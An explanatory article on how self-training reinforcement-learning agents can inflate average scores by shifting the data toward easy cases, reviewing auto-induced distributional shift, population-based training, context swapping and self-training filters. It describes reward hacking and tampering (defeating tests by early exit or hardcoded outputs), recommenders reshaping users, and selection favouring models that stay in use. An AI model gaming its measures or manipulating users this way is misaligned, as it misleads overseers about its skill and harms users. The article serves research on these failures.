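# How an agent that produces its own training data can raise its score by changing the data

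## How can an agent's score rise when its skill does not?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, for example by moving a robot arm, playing a game, or writing code that a computer then runs. It receives a number, the reward, for what it did, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The agent therefore learns from a record of its own actions. In most other machine learning, people assemble the data beforehand, and nothing the program does during training changes them.

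Language models now learn this way too. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on models that take actions, developers have already used almost the entire internet as training text. Agents that interact with the world can supply new material. The book describes a loop in which the model acts, the record of its actions becomes training data, and the improved model acts again.

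Trainers track the progress of an agent that produces its own training data largely by its average score. That average can rise because the agent gets better at its cases. It also rises if the data shift towards cases the agent already handles well, even if the agent has learned nothing.

### The basic terms

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course on reinforcement learning, defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes its parameters, the numbers that determine how likely each action is in each situation. A trajectory, also called a rollout or episode, is the complete sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. For a language model, it may be a single answer to one question. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find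 the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories that the policy itself produces.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by whether the training data are offline (a fixed dataset), off-policy (produced by some other policy) or on-policy (produced by the policy now in training, or by its version a step or so earlier). In ordinary machine learning, a falling loss (the error measure that training reduces) is a good sign. In on-policy training, as *Part 3* of OpenAI's course explains, the data change with the parameters, so a falling loss on one batch does not guarantee improvement. OpenAI advises ignoring the loss and watching the average return, which is sound as long as the cases being averaged stay the same.

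The simplest way to train an agent from rewards is to make each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. If nearly every attempt earns some reward, this makes even mediocre actions more likely. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, the average reward expected in that situation, and call the difference the advantage. An attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. The probabilities of all possible actions must sum to one, so an equal push on every action cancels out.

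*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a way to get a baseline with less compute, which DeepSeek later used to train its reasoning model R1. Earlier methods needed a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. In GRPO, the policy attempts the same question several times, and the average reward of those attempts is the baseline. The DeepSeek team used 64 attempts per question and drew on about 144,000 questions.

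Suppose the agent answers a question eight times and is right six times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The baseline is 0.75, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. The original method then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.43, which gives +0.58 and −1.73. Some later work, such as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), omits the division. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of GRPO on tasks that are too easy or too hard.

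GRPO computes a separate baseline for each question. A right answer gets no extra credit for the question being easy, because most other attempts at that question were also right. The average reward across all questions, which trainers plot, is not adjusted for difficulty in this way.

### Splitting a change in the score

Let x be a kind of case, p(x) the share of the data that this kind makes up, and s(x) the agent's average score on it. The overall average is

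J = Σ p(x) s(x)

with the sum running over all kinds of case. After some training both the shares and the scores may differ. Adding and subtracting the quantity Σ p_old(x) s_new(x), which is the new agent's average on the old mix, splits the change in J exactly:

J_new − J_old = Σ p_old(x) Δs(x) + Σ Δp(x) s_new(x)

Here Δ means new minus old. The skill term, Σ p_old Δs, measures how much the agent has improved on the cases it started with. The mix term, Σ Δp s_new, measures how much the average score changed because the mix of cases changed.

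An agent that scores 0.9 on easy cases and 0.2 on hard ones averages 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 when its data is half easy and half hard. If the data becomes 90% easy and the agent doesn't change, its average rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. The skill term is zero, so the whole gain comes from the mix term, 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.28.

The mix term depends on the difference between the agent's scores on easy and hard cases, because the two shares sum to one and an increase in one is an equal decrease in the other. An agent that scored 0.55 on everything could not raise or lower its average by changing the mix. In the example, the average can rise to at most 0.9, when no hard cases remain.

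The average can rise even when skill falls. If the agent's scores slip to 0.85 on easy cases and 0.15 on hard ones during the same drift, the average still rises from 0.55 to 0.78, although on the original mix it would have fallen to 0.50. *DRED* (2024) reports a milder version in video-game experiments where a sampler chose the training levels adaptively. In some games, scores held up on the sampler's mix but dropped over the full set of training levels.

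The drift can also slow learning. With GRPO and eight independent attempts per question, the agent in the example gets all eight right on about 43% of the easy questions and all eight wrong on about 17% of the hard ones. The agent learns nothing from these groups, which make up about 30% of all groups when half the questions are easy and about 40% when nine tenths are. The share of useful practice therefore falls as the score rises.

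How much of a gain the formula attributes to skill depends on whether the improvement is weighted by the old mix of cases or the new one, and that choice is a convention. Suppose the agent's score on hard cases rises from 0.2 to 0.6, its score on easy cases stays at 0.9, and the data shift from half easy to nine tenths easy. The average rises from 0.55 to 0.87, a gain of 0.32. If the improvement is weighted by the old mix, 0.20 of the gain comes from skill and 0.12 from the change in mix. If it is weighted by the new mix, only 0.04 comes from skill and 0.28 from the change in mix. Both splits add up to 0.32. The old mix is the better choice for a trainer who wants to know whether the agent has improved at the original job, so the formula above uses it.

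### How the agent comes to set the mix

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps one part of the data out of the agent's reach. In OpenAI's notation the probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π is

P(τ|π) = ρ₀(s₀) × Π P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ|sₜ)

where ρ₀ is the distribution of starting situations, P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) the environment's response to an action, and the product runs over all steps of the attempt. The policy appears at every step, so the agent has a large say in which situations it passes through. It does not appear in ρ₀. Let x be the starting situation, such as a mathematics question or a game level, and let s(x) be the expected return from there. Then p is simply ρ₀, the designer sets it, and the mix term is zero whatever the agent does. The GRPO training in *DeepSeekMath* fits this picture, since the program sampled each batch of questions from a list that people had drawn up.

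An agent that learns autonomously can lose this protection in several ways. If it works for weeks without a reset, each job starts where the last one ended, so the starting point depends on the agent's earlier actions. An attempt that runs out of time before anyone can grade it may never reach the training data, and hard cases run out of time more often. If the cases are people, they can also leave. Some training designs filter attempts deliberately. Wang and colleagues describe a method that trains only on correct answers, which come disproportionately from easy questions. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) keeps only attempts with a nonzero advantage, so which questions count depends on the agent's results. If the agent writes its own tasks, any task it never writes has a share of zero.

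*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the general phenomenon. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own behaviour. A program that learned to predict car crashes from summer data will get different data when snow falls, but that shift does not qualify because the program did not cause it. The paper's leading example is a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. Its score can rise because it gets better at predicting, or because its choices have changed the users in ways that make them easier to predict.

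The recommender can change its audience in two ways, which affect different parts of the formula. If inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away and attract extreme ones, the mix of users, p, changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The articles may also change the interests of a reader who stays, so that the same person now clicks more predictably. Statisticians call this concept shift. If x stands for the individual reader, this second change raises s(x) and so counts towards the skill term, although the recommender has become no more skilful. How well the formula separates skill from changes in the data therefore depends on how x describes the cases. To catch the second kind of change, x has to include the reader's interests as well as identity, so that a reader with new interests counts as a new case.

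The definition does not require the shift to help the learner. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) uses the same term for a shift that caused problems. In this OpenAI project, a model summarised passages of a book, then summarised the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. The model trained on summaries written by an earlier model, but when it ran the full procedure it had to work from its own, which differed from those it had trained on. The shift grew worse at higher levels. The OpenAI team did not measure its size systematically, but they found that further training on the lowest level generally produced better-rated summaries one level up.

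When a shift does help, the training update need not have aimed at it. The standard derivation of the update assumes that the environment does not depend on the agent's parameters θ. If the mix of cases does depend on them, the full derivative of the average score is

∇J = Σ p(x) ∇s(x) + Σ s(x) ∇p(x)

where ∇ stands for the rate of change as the parameters change. When every case is a separate episode, the usual update estimates Σ p∇s, the direction that improves the agent on the cases it has, and leaves out Σ s∇p, the direction that brings in easier ones. The mix may still move as a side effect of other learning, and the average score moves with it. Some training procedures go further and do pick up Σ s∇p, as Krueger and colleagues showed in small test problems.

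### When designers want the shift

In much of reinforcement learning, the agent is meant to change the situations it meets. A robot that has learned to walk spends less time on the floor, and a chess program that plays well makes its later positions easier by reaching more winning ones. The advantage of an action includes the rewards in the situations it leads to, so steering towards good situations counts as acting well.

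In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) made this part of the gain explicit. They wrote the improvement from an old policy to a new one as a sum over situations. Each term is how often the new policy visits a situation, multiplied by the average advantage of the new policy's actions there. The new frequencies are hard to work with because they depend on the unknown new policy, so Schulman and colleagues used the old frequencies instead, much as the skill term keeps the old mix. They proved that the true return falls short of this approximation by at most 4εγα²/(1 − γ)², where α is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities in any one situation, ε is the largest advantage in absolute size, and γ, a number below one, discounts later rewards. Halving α cuts the possible shortfall to a quarter, so treating the visits as fixed causes little error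 for a single small update. Over many updates the visits can change completely, which is a success when a robot learns to swim, hop or walk, as simulated robots did in their experiments.

Shifts outside the episode can be welcome too. Krueger and colleagues describe a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and fewer crashes happen, so the system alters its own data by making its predictions false, which is the intended result. The news recommender that changes its readers also alters its data, but its designers wanted better predictions of the interests readers already had. Krueger and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the change agrees with the designer's goal. They call what the recommender does a form of cheating, since the algorithm changes the task instead of solving it.

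An agent can earn the same reward by improving its skill or by moving to easier data, because the designer rewarded an accurate prediction or a high average without specifying how to achieve it. This can lead to reward hacking. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on making AI systems do what people intend, uses that term for cases where an agent looks highly proficient by the chosen measure but falls short by human standards. A drift towards easy cases fits this description whenever the designer meant the cases to be fixed.

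The data don't show whether the designer meant the mix of tasks to stay fixed. Suppose a customer-service agent can pass requests to a human colleague, and it starts passing on nearly all the hard ones. Its success rate on the requests it keeps goes up. This is good judgment if the company wanted each request to go to whoever could deal with it best, but the success rate is badly misleading if the company wanted to know how many of its staff it could do without. The trajectories, the grades and the change in the mix of tasks are the same in both cases.

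A designer could try to write the distinction into the reward by penalizing every undesirable way of raising the score. Krueger and colleagues consider this intractable in real settings, because someone would have to judge all possible strategies and side effects in advance. They see rewards learned from human feedback as a promising alternative, but an agent could still please the people who give the feedback by changing what they like. A cruder remedy is to fix the starting distribution. The agent then has no influence over how an episode starts, and whatever it does to its situation afterward counts as skill.

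### Altering the grader

An agent can also raise its score without gaining skill by interfering with the grading, which is easy to confuse with changing the cases. Ji and colleagues call this reward tampering and treat it as a special case of reward hacking. An agent may corrupt the function that computes the reward or the information that the function receives. The training environment in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) contains 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and an agent can defeat the grader by ending the program before any test runs, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs.

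With the agent of the earlier example, three quite different histories produce the same headline score.

| What happened | Share of easy cases | Reported score, easy | Reported score, hard | Reported average | True average on the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| The agent got better at hard cases | 50% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The data drifted to easy cases | 90% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
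| The agent fooled the grader on hard cases | 50% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

When an agent fools the grader, individual grades are wrong. A trainer can detect this by regrading a sample of the hard answers with a better grader, and can prevent it by closing the loopholes, as *Shallow Beliefs* did in a patched version of its environment used for comparison. Neither step detects or prevents a drift in the data, because each grade in the drifted data is correct and a perfect grader would give the same score of 0.83.

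## Why would a learner exploit this when it is trained only on immediate results?

The benefit of easier data comes later. A customer-service agent that drives away a difficult customer today gains nothing until tomorrow, when the remaining customers are easier to satisfy. Training that credits each action only with its immediate reward should therefore not encourage the agent to drive customers away. Researchers call a learner trained this way myopic. In reinforcement learning, a designer makes a learner myopic by setting the discount factor γ, the weight on later rewards, to zero. Supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict known answers, is already myopic because each update only reduces the error on the current predictions.

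Krueger and colleagues tested whether myopia gives this protection. Plain myopic learners nearly always behaved as hoped. But when a second layer of training ranked several learners and copied the best ones, many learners began to give up immediate reward for easier conditions later. The reward and each learner's myopic update rule had not changed.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, which depends on the task and on how the designer measures performance. A present incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. It is hidden if no amount of capacity and training would lead to this, so whether an incentive is hidden depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. A learner pursues an incentive if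 it actually shows the behaviour, and eschews it otherwise.

The news recommender has an incentive to drive readers away whenever some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others. A myopic algorithm can hide this incentive, because no update reflects how a recommendation changes the later audience. Even when the algorithm reveals the incentive, the learner may not pursue it, because working out which articles drive which readers away may be too hard or because improving its predictions may raise its score more. Supervised learning has a similar incentive. A model would score higher if it fitted the test questions, and developers hide that incentive by keeping the test set out of training.

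*Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, an earlier workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, said that a second layer of training can create a hidden incentive. The 2020 paper instead treats the incentive as already present and revealed by the second layer. If so, a designer who changes only the algorithm, and not the reward or the environment, can't assume that the behaviour will stay the same.

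Hiding an incentive from a learner is a weaker measure than forbidding a behaviour, because the learner may still do it by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to hide the incentive anyway. A recommender with no incentive to change its readers' opinions will sometimes change them, for instance by showing them a good argument, whereas one with an incentive to keep opinions fixed would have a reason to withhold that argument.

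It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a learner's algorithm hides an incentive. A learner that never drives readers away may have an algorithm that hides the incentive to do so, or it may be too weak to learn how. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that any learner should pursue the incentive if its algorithm reveals it. They called these environments unit tests, after the small checks programmers write for single functions.

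### A wrong guess that makes the next round easier

The first test is a prediction problem with no inputs. In each round the learner guesses two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers come from bell curves centred on zero, so the best guess for each is zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ² when a hidden state s is 1. When s is 0, y₁ is exactly zero, so a guess of zero is perfect. The learner's guess for y₂ sets the state for the next round, which is 0 if the guess is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

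Guessing c for y₂ instead of zero adds c² to the expected squared error, so a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 in the current round. In the next round it removes σ², the whole unavoidable error on y₁. If σ² is larger than 0.25, a learner that makes this guess in every round has a lower average error than one that always makes the best guess. Its error is lower because its guesses lead to rounds with less unavoidable error, not because it predicts better.

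Krueger and colleagues trained the plain learner by stochastic gradient descent, which moves each guess in the direction that reduces the current error. On average, this moves a guess of c back towards zero. The reduction in error on y₁ comes in a later round, so the current update doesn't take it into account. The further a learner's guess for y₂ goes above 0.5, the worse it fails the test.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

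In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. In the second unit test a single agent plays against the action it took one round earlier. Its reward is

R = [1 if it cooperated last round] − ½ × [1 if it cooperates now] − ½

which gives four possible values.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
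| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting raises the agent's reward by 1/2 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The agent does not observe its last action, and its policy is a single adjustable number that determines how likely it is to defect.

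The test separates the two parts of the derivative from the previous section. If the agent cooperates with probability q, it starts a share q of its rounds in the good state, and its long-run average reward is (q − 1)/2. The average therefore rises by 1/2 for each unit of q, which is the sum of two opposing effects. With the mix of states held fixed, more cooperation lowers the average at a rate of 1/2, but the change in the mix raises it at a rate of 1. A myopic update includes only the first effect, so it pushes towards defection even though more cooperation would raise the average.

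For the plain learner, Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE, the reward-proportional update from the previous section, with γ set to zero. A learner passes if it learns to defect, because defection is the sign that it ignores how its actions change its own future conditions. As a check, they also varied how much immediate reward a learner gives up by cooperating. When cooperating doesn't reduce immediate reward, or increases it, cooperation is not evidence of a revealed incentive, and these versions show how much of it arises from chance or poor optimisation.

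The plain learners passed both tests, with almost no exceptions.

### Adding an outer loop

Many training set-ups have an inner loop, in which a learner updates itself, and an outer loop, which uses the results to adjust the learning process. Krueger and colleagues chose population-based training, a method from 2017 that trains many learners in parallel. After every interval of T inner steps, it does the following:

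1. It measures the performance of each learner.
2. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%.
3. It makes small random changes to the hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a trainer normally picks beforehand.

The copies include the learned parameters as well as the settings, so the outer loop selects directly among behaviours, many times in a single run. Most outer loops have less control. For example, a typical hyperparameter search can affect a learner's behaviour only through its settings.

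With population-based training added, learners often failed both tests. Krueger and colleagues ran the prisoner's dilemma with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and failures were more common with large populations and short intervals. Short intervals let the outer loop act more often, and large populations are more likely to contain an extreme learner for it to copy. The agents start with random policies. With the distribution the researchers used, the most cooperative of 10 agents typically starts out cooperating about 82% of the time, and the most cooperative of 1,000 about 96%.

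### Why selection undoes myopia

Krueger and colleagues put forward two causes, and tested each with an algorithm that has one property and lacks the other.

One cause is that the outer loop works over a longer time-scale than the inner updates. By the end of an interval, a learner's reward depends on the states that its own earlier actions produced. A consistent cooperator then receives 0 and a consistent defector −1/2, so the cooperator ranks higher, although every inner update pushed it towards defecting. One experiment isolated this effect by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the last T rounds. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, because when T is 1 the total is a single reward, which cooperating lowers.

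Population-based training led to cooperation even with T at 1, when it ranked learners after every round on that round's reward alone. The time-scale can't explain this. The other cause is a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state it starts from. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round, so it starts from the good state. The ranking then wrongly attributes the benefit of that state to the learner's current action.

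The paper illustrates this with five learners and no inner loop. All five cooperate and receive 0. Then learner 1 switches to defecting and gets 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over learner 2. In the next round, learner 2 gets 1/2 because it defects after cooperating, but learner 1 gets −1/2 because it has now defected twice in a row. The paper ends its account there and notes that the cycle repeats. By the rules of the example, though, both defectors get −1/2 in the following round while the three cooperators still get 0, so copies of cooperators begin to replace the defectors. After five rounds everyone cooperates again. Defecting therefore raises a learner's score for only one round, after which its own earlier defection lowers its rank.

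Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning, a common method that needs no outer loop, as the control for correlation. It keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They set γ to zero, so that the estimates covered only immediate reward, and had the learner explore in 10% of rounds. If rounds followed cooperation and defection equally often, the estimate would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But a learner that mostly repeats its last action usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. The two estimates can then end up almost equal.

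Q-learning cooperated in 80 to 90% of rounds in three of the five runs that the paper shows, and in 10 of 30 runs overall. In the cooperating runs, its estimates for cooperating and defecting both hovered around −0.07. Averages of −0.07 for both actions mean that about 7% of cooperations followed a defection and about 43% of defections followed a cooperation. Since the learner must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, these rates imply cooperation in about 86% of rounds, which is within the observed range. The learner therefore keeps returning to defection. A defection after cooperation earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting, and then several defections in a row lower it again.

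This failure depended on how the learner was started. The researchers gave it one artificial memory of defecting and getting −1/2, and always started it in the good state. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. With it, the learner was still cooperating after 50,000 rounds, but the researchers had no proof that it would do so forever.

Later theory casts doubt on permanent cooperation but doesn't rule out very long spells of it. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied environments in which the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as its action. They proved that learners that estimate the value of actions, as Q-learning does, can converge only to a policy whose actions are all optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Steady cooperation fails this condition in the unit test, because after past cooperation,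 defecting gives a reward of 1/2 and cooperating gives 0. The lapses are therefore expected, since the learner can stay near cooperation but can't converge to it.

Economists have found the same pattern between separate learners. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) simulated pairs of Q-learners in prisoner's dilemmas and found cycles of cooperation and defection. The learners had no memory of past play, so neither could punish the other for defecting. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, proved for a class of competitive games that such cooperation disappears in the long run if the learners keep exploring. This can take extremely long, and the time grows faster than exponentially when the learners put a high weight on later rewards. The proof covers two players, not a learner facing its own past, so it doesn't settle what happens in the unit test,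 but it shows why 50,000 rounds of cooperation are weak evidence that the cooperation is permanent.

REINFORCE avoids the correlation because, in any one round, it draws an action at random from the current policy, independently of the state the agent starts from. The good state therefore raises the reward of both actions equally, and the comparison between them is fair on average. Q-learning compares rewards from different periods, and population-based training compares learners that are each in a state they produced themselves. In both cases, the policy and the starting state vary together.

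### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy that leaves the reward and the outer loop in place and breaks the link between a learner and the state it created. They called it context swapping. It works as follows:

1. The trainer runs N learners in parallel, with N copies of the environment.
2. At time t, learner i acts in copy number (i + t) mod N, which means that it moves one copy along each round and returns to the first copy after the last.
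3. The learner acts, receives its reward, and moves on. Whatever state it leaves behind becomes the starting state of the next learner to arrive.

If N is larger than the interval T, no learner returns to the same copy before the outer loop next ranks the population. A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2 in reward, but the benefit of 1 goes to another learner it is ranked against. Cooperating therefore worsens its relative position both by lowering its own reward and by raising a competitor's.

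Rerunning the five-learner example with rotation shows the reversal. The table gives the number of defectors after each round of copying. Both columns use the same rules and the same first defection.

| Round | Defectors if learners stay put | Defectors if learners rotate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 |

When the learners rotate, a cooperator takes over the bad state left by the first defector, gets −1, ranks last, and becomes a copy of a defector. The same then happens to the remaining cooperators. The designer of a myopic learner wants this result.

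In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the undesired behaviour to nearly the level of the plain learners, and no Q-learning run ended in mostly cooperative behaviour. However, with a population of 10 and selection after every round, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not explain this exception. One possible reason is that frequent copying fills a small population with near-identical learners, so the next learner to arrive often has the same policy as the one that left. This would partly restore the correlation that rotation should remove.

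Context swapping also requires many copies of the environment that do not influence one another and stay similar enough for one policy to suit them all. It did not work in the same paper's simulated news recommender, where the copies drifted apart. Other proposals change what the agent learns from instead of where it acts. For example, path-specific objectives leave out rewards that arrive by unwanted routes.

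### Outer loops in current training

The unit tests have both an outer loop that selects among learners and a selection score that depends on conditions the learners themselves have changed. Current training often has the first, but whether it has the second depends on which score the outer loop uses.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied population-based training to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, training eight learners at a time on puzzles, mathematics and tool-use tasks. Their method copies weights from stronger learners to weaker ones and can change learners' settings during a run, including how they sample training tasks. On a set of logic puzzles, starting from poor settings, eight independent learners averaged 41% on the final test and the population-based learners averaged 76%. A version that copied learners but never changed their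 settings still reached 70%, so most of the gain came from selecting directly among weights, which also made the outer loop effective in the unit tests.

Xu and colleagues rank their learners on a fixed set of validation tasks, separate from the training tasks. A learner that drifts towards easy training tasks therefore ranks higher only if the drift also improves its results on the fixed set. Validation scores can still rise with no change in the learner's weights, because the method can also change the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into an answer, and the learner uses that temperature during validation. Users of the finished system would benefit from a better temperature too, though.

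If the outer loop used training reward instead, it would favour settings that let the data become easier. Take the agent from the previous section, which scores 0.9 on easy cases and 0.2 on hard ones. Suppose one hyperparameter setting raises its score on hard cases to 0.4 and keeps the data half easy, while another leaves both scores unchanged and lets the data become 90% easy. Their training averages are 0.65 and 0.83, so a search for the highest training average would choose the second setting, even though the agent learned nothing. On a fixed half-and-half set, the scores are 0.65 and 0.55, and the search would choose the first. Selecting on training reward therefore creates pressure towards easier data even if no learner looks ahead.

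The length of the interval also determines which strategies an outer loop can reward. Shorter intervals cause more failures in the prisoner's dilemma because cooperation raises the score after one round, so even very frequent selection can reward it, and more selection means more pressure. When a benefit takes longer to appear, frequent selection can favour quick gains instead. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) found this in experiments with simulated robots, where frequent selection favoured settings such as low learning rates and the population got stuck on mediocre solutions. The benefit of a high learning rate may take many millions of steps to appear. An agent that needs months to change its users would likewise gain little from an outer loop that selects every hour.

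To improve performance, Doulazmi and colleagues tried to cover both ranges by splitting 32 agents into four groups that selected at different intervals, the longest 50 times the shortest. If the slow groups are better at finding strategies with delayed benefits, they should also be better at finding ways to change the data that raise the score later.

Checkpoint selection is a simpler and much more common outer loop. A trainer saves the model at intervals during a run and keeps the version that scores best. This selects directly among weights, but usually only once, so it exerts far less pressure than copying learners throughout a run. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), on agents that work in a computer terminal, picks the checkpoint with the highest success rate on validation tasks and reserves the final benchmark for reporting. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied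 meaning, selects on the training reward itself, computed on a fresh set of questions from the same self-generation pipeline that made its training data. The set stays the same for every checkpoint of a given model, so a later checkpoint can't raise its score by making the questions easier. But a pipeline bias towards easy questions would affect both training and selection.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) notes that most papers on this kind of training don't specify how they chose their checkpoints. In its recomputed results, choosing peak checkpoints instead of those at a fixed training budget added between 1.7 and 2 points to the average score. Some of that gain may be real, since models can deteriorate late in training, but the highest of many noisy scores is also biased upwards by luck. The gain is small compared with the changes in the unit tests, and it doesn't involve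 changing the data.

Choosing among a model's outputs can exploit a faulty score without any training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimising a language model system: updating its weights, choosing among its outputs, and revising its prompts. All three can raise the score by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes, and where those mistakes occur affects which behaviour each one favours. A safeguard built for weight updates, such as myopia, may therefore not protect a system that also selects among outputs or rewrites its prompts.

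Nobody seems to have run the unit tests, or an equivalent, on checkpoint selection or hyperparameter search for current language models. Xu and colleagues report accuracy and task completion, which would not show whether their outer loop had revealed an incentive. The direct evidence is still Krueger and colleagues' experiments with very small learners. They show that an outer loop can undo myopia, but give no estimate of how often this happens when the learner is a language model, the tasks reset after each attempt, and the trainer selects on a fixed validation set. The unit tests give reason to expect little effect under those conditions, because the learner leaves no state behind that could improve its later score.

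The conditions are less protective across generations of models. Developers deploy the models that do well and build new ones from them, and the deployed models affect the users and data that the next generation learns from. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues on theoretical grounds that this selection could favour patterns of behaviour that give up current reward if doing so makes a model more likely to stay in use. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulates selection between generations, using benchmark scores to determine which models have more descendants, but its populations are abstract sets of beliefs, not trained models.

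## What happens when only some of the agent's attempts are used for training?

Selection also happens within a single training run, among one agent's attempts. Trainers commonly discard attempts that gave a wrong answer, ran out of time or crashed, for practical reasons, and update the agent on the rest. But the agent's behaviour affects which attempts are kept, so the agent can change the mix of its training data even when people wrote every question and the trainer presents them in fixed proportions.

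Let p(x) be the share of cases of kind x that the trainer hands out. Let a(x) be the inclusion probability, the chance that an attempt on such a case, once made, goes into a training update. The mix in the training data is then

p_train(x) = p(x) a(x) / Σ p(x′) a(x′)

with the sum running over all kinds of case. If a(x) is the same for every kind, it cancels, and the mix stays as it was however many attempts the trainer throws away. The mix shifts when attempts on some kinds of case survive more often than attempts on others. The trainer still sets p(x), unless the agent also writes its own tasks, which is the subject of the next section.

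### Keeping only correct answers

In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a language model writes solutions to a set of questions, a program compares their final answers with the known ones, and the model trains on the solutions whose final answers match. The inclusion probability a(x) therefore equals the model's solve rate on x.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Of every 100 attempts, 45 are correct answers to easy questions and 5 are correct answers to hard ones. If the trainer keeps only correct answers, 90% of the training data comes from easy questions. More attempts per question don't change this share, but they produce correct answers to more of the hard questions. The chance of solving a given hard question at least once is 10% with one attempt, 19% with two and 57% with eight. If the trainer keeps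 at most one correct answer per question, eight attempts reduce the easy share from 90% to 64%.

The surplus of easy solutions does less damage in a single small update than it seems to. Training only on right answers is the reward-proportional update from the first section without a baseline, so on fresh attempts its average direction still raises the average score on the original mix. Easy questions supply more right answers, but each has less effect because an answer with a probability of 0.9 has little room to rise. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per question, the average push is the same for a question solved 90% of the time (0.9 × 0.1) as for one solved 10% of the time (0.1 × 0.9).

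The trouble comes from reusing one batch of solutions for many training steps, as self-training usually does. After the first few steps, the model has little left to learn from the easy questions, but they still make up nine tenths of the batch, and a hard question that the model never solved contributes nothing.

In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) ran this loop with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared the models' own solutions with the original training set. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, the self-generated data contained a smaller share of hard problems. The solutions were also shorter and had lower perplexity, which means the text was easier for a language model to predict. Ding and colleagues call this tail narrowing because the rare and difficult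 end of the data shrinks from round to round.

When the models made only one or two attempts per question on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, three of the four ended up less accurate than after ordinary training on the original solutions. With more attempts they improved, mostly in the first round, and stopped improving after the third.

Ding and colleagues then added a reference solution for every question that a model had failed to solve. Accuracy rose for every model and every number of attempts. This is good evidence that the gaps matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the mix of questions, because the reference solutions also supplied reasoning that the models could not produce themselves. The perplexity result is also weak evidence, since a model's own text usually has lower perplexity than human text, however hard the question is. The difficulty levels come with the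 dataset and give the cleanest measurement.

The imbalance between easy and hard questions also persists. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) counted how often each question entered training over ten rounds on a set of school science questions. The hard ones entered once or twice, and the easy ones 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 72.4% of the questions in the least-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later, as were 91.2% of those in the most-trained quarter. By chance, only 25% would stay in the same quarter.

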